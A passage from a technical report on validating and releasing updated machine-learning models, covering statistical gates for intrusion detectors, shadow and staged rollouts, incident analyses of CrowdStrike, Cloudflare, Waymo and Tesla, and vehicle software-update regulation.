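Weak challengers also distort comparisons between deployment rules. One rule deployed a challenger only if its average thresholded confidence, the label-free accuracy estimate described earlier, was higher than the incumbent's. On stable CICIDS2017 traffic, this rule beat always deploying by 1.65 points with weak challengers but by only about 0.3 with well-trained ones. A team should therefore fix how it builds challengers before it chooses a deployment rule. This takes more labeling, since the larger training set needs 2,976 more labels per challenger, while the probe needs 32.

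The researchers also replayed real traffic in its original order. The table covers seven of the thirteen replays and shows gains, in points, over never updating the model.

| Replay | Incumbent's balanced accuracy | Always deploy | Probe | Strict probe | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Tuesday's model on Wednesday to Friday | 59.0% | +14.78 | +11.52 | +11.50 | +0.16 |
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday's model on Friday | 51.8% | +35.29 | +27.64 | +28.81 | +0.91 |
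| CICIDS2017, Thursday's model on Friday | 49.0% | +36.07 | +27.71 | +26.51 | +1.56 |
| CICIDS2017, within Wednesday | 84.7% | +6.47 | +6.02 | +5.77 | +0.56 |
| CICIDS2017, within Thursday | 48.3% | +0.88 | +0.88 | +0.42 | 0.00 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on the first 20% | 82.9% | +8.35 | +9.90 | +11.13 | +10.76 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on the first 40% | 84.2% | +7.64 | +8.38 | +8.98 | +6.92 |

Always deploying did no worse than never updating in any of the thirteen cases. On CICIDS2017, the later traffic contained unfamiliar attacks and most of the old models did little better than a coin toss (50%), so almost any update was an improvement and being cautious about deploying hurt performance. On UNSW-NB15, the old models still worked, and both probes did better than always deploying.

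The replays can't show how often harmful updates occur in practice. ToN-IoT, the dataset with the worst harm in the controlled tests, has no timestamps, so it wasn't replayed. The main experiments also used only one type of classifier. Under drift, it raised false alarms on roughly 27% to 31% of harmless flows in two of the datasets, which is far too many for a real network. The researchers also assumed that nobody tampers with the training data or the probe.

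For an operator deciding when to update, the most useful finding may be that the incumbent's recent loss of accuracy predicted how much the challenger would help, while the drift detector's score predicted almost nothing. Across 250 drift alarms in the original setup, the later gain had correlations of −0.67 to −0.70 with the incumbent's recent accuracy and −0.01 to +0.05 with the detector's score. If the incumbent has clearly failed, a reasonable challenger should replace it quickly. A long validation makes more sense when the incumbent still works.

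### How large a gain to require

Replacing a model takes staff time and disrupts people who have learned its habits, so a tiny gain may not be worth it. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues derive the required gain, ε, from costs. If deployment costs U, each wrong answer costs e, and the model will process N flows before the next decision, then

ε = U / (e × N)

Suppose deployment costs $5,000, a wrong answer costs $0.50 on average, and the model will process a million flows. The challenger then has to be at least one percentage point more accurate than the current model to recover the cost of deploying it. Its training cost doesn't count, because that money is already spent and rejecting the challenger would not recover it.

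Using a single cost per error works poorly when attacks are rare. Suppose that, on the network with 10 million flows a day, a challenger catches two more attacks a day, saving $2,000 each, but raises 3,000 more false alarms, each costing $0.30 of an analyst's time. Its net benefit is $4,000 − $900 = $3,100 a day, although it makes almost 3,000 more errors. The operator should assign separate costs to missed attacks and false alarms and compare the total with U.

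The margin also has to suit the size of the probe. On a balanced 32-flow probe, each flow is worth about 3.1 points, so any margin between zero and 3.1 points has the same effect as rejecting ties.

Requiring a margin helps even more over a long series of updates. *TAME* (2026) tested this on edits to a language model's instructions. Without a margin, the program accepted 12 edits per run, and 45% of them did not improve results on separate test data. A margin of one standard error gave about the same final improvement with a third as many edits. A margin of two standard errors ended slightly worse and accepted no edits in 2 of 10 runs.

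### An exact test on a 64-flow probe

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain a challenger's lead. It uses only the flows that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these flows is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose that on a 64-flow probe only the challenger is right on 7 flows and only the incumbent on 3. The chance of at least 7 heads in 10 tosses is

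p = (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.17

The challenger appears to be 6 points more accurate, but two equally good models would produce a lead this large about one time in six. If a probe of 320 flows had 35 deciding flows in the challenger's favour and 15 against, the apparent gain would be the same, but p would be about 0.003, strong evidence that the challenger is better. To pass the usual 5% level, the challenger needs at least five deciding flows, and if there are only five, all must be in its favour. If exactly one model is correct on 1% of flows, finding five such flows takes about 500 labels.

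These probabilities hold only if the team chose the challenger without looking at the probe. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulates a team that tests 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the team's limit, and releases any that passes. When the team tested each candidate at the ordinary 5% significance level, it released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing that level by the number of candidates lowered the rate to 3.0%.

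Teams that accept any gain on their validation data make a milder version of the same mistake. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, checked such updates on data set aside from the start. Across five collections of datasets and tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no real improvement. That share was 38% to 64% for validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

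Sunaryono's alternative divides the labelled data into three parts, picks a candidate using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this with the parts rotated. It accepts the update only if a cautious lower estimate of the gain exceeds a fixed margin. At most 1.7% of the updates it accepted were false improvements, but it also rejects real improvements that are small or uncertain.

### Commit, reject or defer

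After getting p = 0.17, a team might naturally want to label more flows and test again. The confidence sequences described earlier allow this, but an ordinary test doesn't. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) offers another method. After each new observation, it calculates the probability that the ordinary test would find a significant difference at its planned sample size if there were no difference. Testing stops once that probability is high enough.

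The sequential test in the Deusto study gives each labelled flow a score of +1 if only the challenger is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. It keeps a confidence sequence for the average score in each class and makes one of three decisions:

1. Commit if the average of the two lower bounds is above zero.
2. Reject if the average of the two upper bounds is below zero.
3. Otherwise defer. The incumbent stays in service, and the test continues with labels from later windows, up to a limit.

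Averaging the bounds can hide a loss on attacks. If the interval is +6 to +10 points for harmless flows and −4 to +2 for attacks, the lower bounds average +1 and the test accepts the challenger, even though its detection rate for attacks may be 4 points lower. An operator who cares about attacks needs a separate condition for them.

Strict error control, with a formal guarantee over a detector's whole lifetime, became useful only with probes of at least 256 labels, and even then it left 74% to 86% of proposals without a commitment. In the CICIDS2017 replays it kept at most 9% of the improvement achieved by deploying every update. A looser version kept 93% in the controlled tests, using about 578 labels per proposal. None of the 506 updates that the cautious gates accepted in the original setup turned out to be harmful, compared with 39% of those deployed automatically. Many of the 506 came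 from the same streams, so they are not independent results.

Even a perfect test only compares the models on traffic like the probe. Suppose the challenger is 2 points better on current traffic and 20 points worse on last season's. If a tenth of next month's traffic follows the old pattern, the average change is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 points, so deployment does harm even though the probe result was correct for current traffic. More labels from current traffic would not have helped. The operator can predict next month's performance only by assuming that the traffic will resemble the probe, and an attacker can deliberately break that assumption. A gate therefore needs old attacks from the regression suite as well as recent flows, and monitoring has to continue after release.

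Balanced probes are also hard to collect, even when they are small. With 100 attacks in 10 million flows, finding 16 attacks at random means inspecting about 1.6 million flows. Searching among alerts is quicker, but it over-represents attacks that the old model already detects.

### Offline tests, shadow running and parallel trials

The team can collect evidence in three places, and each has a different blind spot.

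| Method | Where the challenger runs | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | On stored or simulated cases | Can include rare and dangerous cases | May not resemble current traffic |
| Shadow running | On live inputs, with no effect on the product | Current data at little risk | Can't show how people or attackers respond |
| Parallel trial | In control for some users, sites or vehicles | Measures real consequences | Exposes people to an unproven model |

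Offline tests become less reliable with reuse, because each result influences the next model. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) calculates how many labelled examples a team needs to compare 32 successive models to within one accuracy point. Even when each new model changes fewer than 10% of predictions, the team needs 29,000 examples if it plans all the models in advance and 67,000 if it adapts each one to earlier results.

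Simulations are still the only safe way to test a crash. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers run each candidate release through simulated conflicts and compare the collisions and serious injuries with set criteria. They also compare the simulated results with the same software's behaviour on a test track.

Shadow running needs few labels, because only disagreements can make one model more accurate than the other. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this in two steps. If it is almost certain that the models disagree on less than 1% of inputs, the new model's accuracy can't have dropped by more than one point, so it passes without any labels. Otherwise, people label a sample of the disagreements. With this 1-point tolerance, 56% of the harmless updates in the tests needed no labels. Those with more disagreement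 needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling randomly chosen inputs.

This shortcut is dangerous for intrusion detection. Suppose the old model catches 95 of the 100 daily attacks and the new one catches none, but they agree on all the harmless traffic. They disagree on only 95 flows in 10 million, or 0.00095%, so a useless detector would pass before anyone had labelled any traffic. It is safer to have analysts check the alarms that only one model raises. This won't reveal attacks that both models miss, but those don't affect the comparison.

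Disagreement can't show which model is better either. In Balachandran's tests, a compressed version of a model disagreed with the original on a median of 15% of inputs and was a median of 14 points less accurate. The Deusto team's rule would deploy such a model, because 15% disagreement counts as a reason to update. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) points out that a useful update has to change some decisions. It therefore has engineers declare in advance where they expect changes, then tests whether changes elsewhere are rare. When an update changes nothing outside the declared area, about 172 unlabelled examples are enough to show that at most 2% of decisions there changed.

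Cars can also run software in shadow mode. The research vehicle in *EDGAR* (2023) has a "ghost mode", in which the driving software receives live sensor data but can't steer or brake. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first proposing a shadow mode on mass-produced cars, to select useful data. According to *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023), shadow mode uses the human driver's decisions as a reference. That reference doesn't work for a driver-monitoring system, which exists because the driver may be wrong. Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if the new model had been in control. For example, if the new model would have braked but the car didn't, the later images show only what happened without braking.

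A parallel trial shows what happens after each model acts, but it is slow when the harm is rare. Suppose the incumbent causes one serious incident per million kilometres and the challenger causes two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model would have to run for about 19 million kilometres, and the challenger would cause about 19 more incidents than the incumbent. A parallel trial is therefore better for learning how drivers respond to a new warning sound than for finding out whether a model misses pedestrians. For a dangerous change, offline tests should come first and shadow running second, with a trial only if both go well.

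### When one missed case can kill

For a model that protects lives, the team has to show that the challenger isn't meaningfully worse at the critical task, even if it is better overall. This is a non-inferiority test. If d is the challenger's recall minus the incumbent's and Δ is the largest acceptable loss, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives the two hypotheses as

H₀: d ≤ −Δ and H₁: d > −Δ

The challenger passes only if the lower confidence limit for d is above −Δ. If Δ is 1 point, a challenger with an estimate of −0.2 and a lower limit of −0.8 passes, but one with an estimate of +1 and a lower limit of −2 fails. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) advises fixing the margin before seeing the data, and making it smaller when a wrong action is much worse than a review.

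A common mistake is to release a model because a test found no significant harm. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the challenger is 20 points worse than the incumbent, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The "no significant harm" rule releases the challenger 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test releases it 0.08% of the time. Less data makes the first rule easier to pass, when it should make a safety check harder to pass.

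The gap was even larger when they simulated 32 groups, one of which had lost slightly more than the permitted 2 points. A rule that blocked release only if a group showed significant harm released the model in 99.7% of trials, because correcting for 32 comparisons made harm harder to establish. Requiring every group to pass its own non-inferiority test reduced this to 2.6%.

Under that requirement, a new model can't be released if it fails the test for any critical group, however good its average is. Such a group might be pedestrians at night, drivers with dark glasses or a family of destructive malware. The 5% level needs no correction for the number of groups, because a harmful model would have to pass the test for the group it harms. But adding groups makes a safe challenger more likely to be rejected. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 12% chance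 of passing them all.

Small groups make this worse. Suppose the two models have equal recall, with 1% of cases caught only by the old model and another 1% only by the new one. By a standard approximation, the group needs about 1,240 cases for the new model to have an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin, and about 124,000 with a 0.1-point margin. Zhang and colleagues also tried their gate on a small image classifier, with 35 to 37 examples per class and a 3-point tolerance. It rejected every proposed update, including those from a run that had improved average accuracy. A method such as *Suitability Filter* (2025) avoids the shortage of labels by replacing them with estimated probabilities that each prediction is correct. But the estimates must be well calibrated on the new data, so the method is a weak basis for overriding a veto.

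A non-inferiority margin above zero allows each update to make the model slightly worse, and these losses can add up. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) require a new version to be non-inferior on both recall and the false-alarm rate and better on at least one. They simulated a developer whose updates each worsen one measure by 2.5 points and improve the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Every update meets a 5-point margin against its predecessor, but after 20 updates both measures are 12.5 points worse. Testing each version against every previously approved model controlled this decline.

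Even an accurately measured average can hide increased harm to one group. Suppose an update to a braking system prevents ten deaths a year among car occupants but causes three among pedestrians. Total deaths fall by seven, but pedestrians face a new risk that they didn't choose. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds it unclear how developers should handle concerns that go beyond net accident statistics. A team that accepts such a trade-off should record it as an ethical decision rather than leave it to a weighted score.

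Vetoing an update usually leaves the old model in place, which is safe only if the old model still works. In the Deusto replays, the most cautious gate often kept detectors that were no better than guessing. The team therefore also needs an absolute performance minimum for both models on each critical group. If neither model meets the minimum at night or in snow, the product should stop relying on either in those conditions until one does.

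## Releasing an update in stages, watching it and reversing it

An updated model that passes every test can still fail on devices, traffic or roads that the tests left out. Operators therefore install it on a few devices first, compare them with the rest, and extend the release only if nothing goes wrong. In two of the best-documented failures of security products, the damage came from files other than the trained model, which was sound. The company had sent those files to its whole network without staging the release.

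### Stages and comparison groups

An operator might release an update first to the company's own machines, then to 1%, 10% and 50% of customers' devices, and finally to everyone. Engineers call the first small group a canary and the later groups rings. After each step, the operator waits for a set period, called the bake-in time, while the devices report crashes, alarms and running speed.

The early groups should include every type of device, operating system and camera in use. Volunteers may have newer equipment than other customers, so an update can work on their devices but fail on older sensors. Choosing devices at random within each type also lets engineers compare updated and unchanged devices over the same hours. Comparing the weeks before and after the update would mix its effect with changes in traffic or weather.

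### How many devices or miles a stage needs

The calculation for sizing a regression suite can also size a stage. If a failure affects a small share p of devices independently, a stage needs about 3/p devices for a 95% chance that the failure appears at least once. The same rule works for days of use or miles driven.

| Failure | Exposure for a 95% chance of seeing it | A stage that provides this |
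|---|---|---|
| Every device crashes | 1 device | One office computer |
| 1 device in 1,000 crashes | 3,000 devices | 1% of 300,000 devices |
| 1 crash per 100,000 device-days | 300,000 device-days | 10,000 devices for 30 days |
| 1 serious driving error per million miles | 3 million miles | 100 cars driving 150 miles a day for 200 days |

A single failure is a clear reason to stop only if the old version never fails in the same way. Suppose the old version crashes once per 1,000 device-days. A stage of 5,000 device-days would have about five crashes even if the update were harmless. A rule that halts the release at ten crashes would stop a harmless update about 3% of the time, but it would catch an update that doubles the crash rate only 54% of the time. With 20,000 device-days and a limit of 30 crashes, the figures are 2% and 95%. All four figures assume a single check at the end of the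 stage. A program that checks continuously needs wider limits, such as the confidence sequences described earlier.

Running a stage on more devices can't always substitute for running it longer. A one-week stage in July will expose the update to no snow, few school buses and no end-of-year accounting, however many devices it includes.

### Halting, recording and reversing

Engineers should set the conditions for halting a release before it starts, so that nobody has to argue about them while devices are failing. Typical conditions are a rise in crashes, errors or response time. A crashed device may not send a report, so the program has to count a missing report as a failure.

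A detector also needs limits on its output. A jump in alarms suggests new false positives, while a drop may mean the detector has begun to miss attacks, as the ageing Android detector did. If nearly every input suddenly gets the same score, the data reaching the model are probably faulty.

To reverse an update, engineers need a record of what each device is running. The record should cover the weights, preprocessing, list of input features, decision threshold and surrounding software, and when the device installed them. These parts have to match, so engineers should release and reverse them together.

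Rolling back to the old version is fastest when the device still stores it and can switch without a server. But rollback restores the weakness the update was meant to fix.

Monitoring has to continue after the last stage because true labels arrive late. If the old version isn't dangerous, engineers can leave a small random group on it for a few weeks to get a fair comparison for effects that appear slowly. Analysts can then label samples from both groups and run the same test attacks against each.

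### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the machine-learning models arrive with new versions of the sensor, which the company tests on its own machines and then with early adopters. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released its pattern-matching rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content, separately and without these stages.

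In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between the 21 inputs listed in this rule type's definition and the 20 that the sensor supplied.

The tests missed the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never needed the missing input. The rules passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and four sets then worked on customers' computers.

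On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in that field. A validation program approved the rule because the program also expected 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that connected later, but those that had already crashed took much longer to recover. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update. A rollback plan therefore has to work on devices that the update has already disabled.

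The rule made the sensor fail the next time Windows reported activity on one of these channels, so a few canary machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike now checks the number of inputs both when engineers build the sensor and when it runs, and its tests try a specific value in every field. New rules go first to a canary group and then to successive groups of machines, with time to watch for problems between stages. Customers can choose when to receive them.

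### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. One of its machine-learning models scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file listing its input features. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network at once so that the model could keep up with new bots.

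On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The model used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit, so Cloudflare's newer traffic-handling software failed and returned error pages.

The older version of that software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules for blocking bots had many false positives. To them, this would have looked like a bad model, although nobody had changed the model's weights. A monitor on the distribution of scores could have detected the problem immediately.

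An automated test detected the outage at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic, but engineers did not stop the faulty files until 14:24. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so some queries produced good files and others bad ones, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern added to the delay by making the engineers suspect an attack, especially when the company's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an earlier file.

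The gradual database change made the fault harder to diagnose because the engineers could not immediately tell which failures came from which version. If every error report had included the feature file's version, the link between the two might have been obvious.

A file that changes every five minutes can't spend a day in each stage, but under heavy traffic even a short stage can reveal rare failures. At 10,000 requests a second, one minute provides 600,000 requests, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects one request in 200,000.

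A second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for around 25 minutes. InfoQ (2026) reports that both outages followed configuration changes that spread almost instantly, although the company already released software in stages.

A third failure, which involved no machine-learning model, happened in February 2026 while Cloudflare was trying to make such changes safer. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic describe a new program that was supposed to remove a few internet address ranges at customers' request. It sent a query with an empty value, received a list of every customer-owned range, and began deleting them all.

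The program deleted ranges gradually, which limited the damage to about 1,100 of 4,306. But no automatic rule stopped it, and it ran for 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. It deleted about 22 ranges a minute, so a limit of 100 deletions would have stopped it in about five minutes. Restoring everything took over four more hours because the program had left customers' settings in several different states. Cloudflare now plans to stop unusually fast or broad changes automatically and to store snapshots that it can restore quickly.

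By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished a system that releases most configuration changes gradually, checks the network's health and reverses a bad change automatically. If the bot detector receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one. If no good file is available, it lets traffic through without a score. This is reasonable for bot detection because an outage usually does more harm than some extra bots, but a detector that protects a hospital's records might need to block the traffic instead.

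### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the Waymo case, the delivery system worked and the driving software was at fault. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis, described the problem to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a filing published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or opposite a stopped school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The filing doesn't state whether the changed part was a learned model, but the update was a regression either way because it caused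 an older feature to misfire.

The filing does not describe the tests that the August release passed. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. An incident in Atlanta that day was reported in the media, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee approved an urgent fix. Waymo rolled it out in steps from 5 November and reached all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

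A small first stage would probably have missed this fault. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 13,000 vehicle-days if the whole fleet was in use. At that rate, 300 cars would have needed about 130 days for a 95% chance of at least one citation, and the chance of getting none in four weeks would have been slightly over half. Citations undercount the real events, so the actual odds of catching the fault would have been somewhat better. Still, a simulated or staged encounter with a stopped bus is a far more efficient test, because the testers don't have to wait for a bus to appear.

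Violations continued after the fix, but the evidence varies in strength. The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD) complained in a letter to Waymo of five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had told it that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since the release took until 17 November.

That explanation can't apply to later incidents. School Transportation News reports that in early December Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven of the district's buses, and that the district then recorded two or three more violations. The car-park test may not have recreated the traffic that made cars drive on. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents in all, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that incidents had continued after the December recall.

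At least one later case had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes an incident on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A better model might have made the query unnecessary, but tests of an update that covered only the car's own decisions would have missed the assistant's errors.

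In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. This could be true even if the fix reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. The rollout ended about eight weeks after the first known case, and roughly 36 school weeks then passed before the inquiry. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period and the fleet drove the same amount each week, an unchanged weekly rate would put about 82% of incidents after the fix. On the same assumptions, if only just over half came afterwards, the rate fell by more than three quarters.

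The public can't tell which is more accurate, because NHTSA's summary marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Other Waymo recalls in 2026 show how a company can restrict a product while it works on a fix. NHTSA records that after cars drove into standing water, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in all affected vehicles by 20 April. In a separate recall over closed construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until new software was ready, according to NHTSA. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two more recalls on 30 November, covering all 4,488 vehicles, after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed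 to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

### Tesla's driver-engagement recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. After a long investigation, NHTSA concluded that its controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for such a system. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 for every model with Autopilot and sent out a software update with five parts:

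- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the lever, so that drivers are less likely to mistake which functions are active
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger and higher warning text on two models

NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID RQ24009* (May 2024) explains why the regulator opened an inquiry into this remedy. Cars with the update had been in 20 crashes of the kinds the regulator had investigated before. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost grip; and in five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the speed control stayed on.

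NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The result applies only when the camera is covered, but that is when the other checks have to work.

The one-pull option was meant to address confusion about which functions were active, but it was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. An installation count of 100% would therefore overstate how many cars had the full remedy turned on. Better training data or a slower rollout would not have corrected this fault in the release's design.

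The count of twenty crashes can't show whether the update helped, because the crash rate depends on how far the cars drove. Twenty crashes over 200 million miles is one per 10 million miles, but over a billion miles it is one per 50 million. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, the number of warnings, and the date each car installed the update. Even with these data, it is hard to compare cars with and without the update, because drivers who install updates late may differ from those who install them at once. Tesla had also adjusted the new monitoring after release and sent out separate updates for two related kinds of crash, so a later improvement could have several causes.

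In the letter, NHTSA also asks how Tesla tested the changes with people and whether Tesla had predicted how the changes would affect crashes. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

### What companies publish about release criteria

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare publish the order of their stages and the kinds of signals they watch, but not the size of each stage, the waiting time or the failure rate that triggers a halt. CrowdStrike lists crashes, spikes in false positives and performance problems as reasons to stop a new set of rules. The list leaves out a fall in the share of attacks caught, which is harder to measure but can matter more. Cloudflare sends changes to free customers first in at least one system, and moves more slowly with its most critical services.

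Waymo's filing names the committees that approved the fix and the recall, and mentions "successful validation" without giving the standard the fix had to meet. When deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison helps judge the overall danger, but comparing an update with the previous software is more useful. Tesla's criteria are even less visible, since NHTSA had to ask for the expected and actual crash reduction from each related update.

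Companies have some reason to keep their thresholds for halting an update private, because an attacker who knows the thresholds for a malware detector could try to stay below them or trigger a halt on purpose. This reason is much weaker for driving software, where a published limit on school-bus violations, for example, would be hard to exploit.

### What incident records can show

Incident records are good evidence of how failures happen. The CrowdStrike report shows step by step how a wildcard kept several layers of tests from detecting a missing input. Other engineers can check whether the same failure could happen in their own systems.

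The records can't show how often updates fail, because companies rarely publish anything about harmless ones. Cloudflare mentions that one of its systems started more than 50 releases in one week. Even if none caused harm, 50 releases would support only the claim that fewer than about 6% fail. A regulator's investigation is not proof of harm. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the four-year-old inquiry in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

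Public records are also more likely to include failures that are easy to see, such as a crashed computer or a car passing a school bus. When a malware detector stops recognising an old malware family, the failure may go unnoticed until someone investigates a break-in. None of the security incidents described here involved an update that lowered a model's detection rate, even though such losses are common in the experiments on updated detectors. Their absence from public records is weak evidence that they are rare in practice.

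## What regulators and standards require of an update

Companies choose most of their own release criteria, but laws in many countries govern how they prepare and record an update. Few of these laws require evidence that the new model still handles the cases the old one did, so a company can follow the rules and still release a model that fails on important ones.

### Software updates for vehicles

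In much of the world, a government authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the carmaker can sell it. UN Regulation 156 extends this system to updates. It took effect in January 2021, according to *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. The European Union has phased the regulation in since 2022. Since 7 July 2026 it has covered all new complete vehicles whose makers issue updates that affect approved characteristics, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority.

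The carmaker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. An authority audits these procedures, and the certificate lasts up to three years. The UN regulation (2021) also requires the carmaker to record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect, any effect on an approved system, and confirmation that it passed validation. The regulation does not set a pass mark for validation.

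New weights fall under these rules because the regulation defines software as digital data as well as instructions. It is harder to say whether the rules cover a model that changes its own weights on the road, because the regulation defines an update as a package, and adaptation inside the car doesn't involve one. But the carmaker must still be able to verify that the software in a vehicle matches its records, which include checksums or similar data. Any change to the weights changes their checksum. Switching between stored settings avoids this problem because the carmaker can record a checksum for each setting.

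The RXSWIN is an identifier that links a vehicle's software to a specific approval. Under the original regulation, it has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars could therefore run different model weights under the same RXSWIN, so an investigator would also need the carmaker's register of software versions.

Under Regulation 156, the carmaker first decides whether an update affects an approval. India has similar rules, and ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024) explains that a carmaker can release an update without contacting the authority if it doesn't affect any approved system. Under Regulation 156, the carmaker has to consider, among other things, whether the old test results still cover the changed vehicle, which is difficult to answer for a retrained model. New weights can change any decision, so on a strict reading the old results never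 cover a retrained model, and every retraining would go to the authority. Almost none would on a loose reading, in which the old results always apply because the model still has the same job.

The regulation also requires a vehicle to be able to restore the previous software, or reach a safe state, if a wireless update fails or stops partway. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive worse.

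Governments have adopted a revised version of Regulation 156 by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Under one proposed reading in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the revision requires an RXSWIN, a software identification number, for every approval that the carmaker assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system. Other proposals would add software identification to 13 UN regulations, including those on emergency braking and lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Germany has had problems when one authority certifies a carmaker's procedures and another approves the vehicle. Germany wants a single authority to do both, but the UK has objected that this would have large consequences for carmakers that use several authorities.

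### Cybersecurity and automated driving

UN Regulation 155 applies the same kind of audit to cybersecurity. The carmaker must show how it identifies threats, manages suppliers and monitors attacks on vehicles in use, and must report to the authority at least once a year. For a learned model, a sensible threat assessment would include both the training data and the update channel, since tampering with either can change the weights.

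In June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), carmakers will need an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life. They will also have to show that the driving system performs at least as well as a competent human driver, and monitor and report its performance after deployment. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two forms of the rules: UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's type approvals, and a parallel technical regulation that also suits countries where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

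Regulation 185 has probably not taken effect yet. The United Nations (2026) sent governments formal notice of it only on 30 July, and the underlying agreement gives them six months to object, although UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. The treatment of updates may also need more work, since "system updates and thresholds" was still on the working group's list of topics in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

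### Europe's test for distraction warnings

The EU has a specific test for distraction-warning systems, one kind of model this report covers. New vehicle types have needed such a system since July 2024, and all new cars and vans have needed one since 7 July 2026 (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026).

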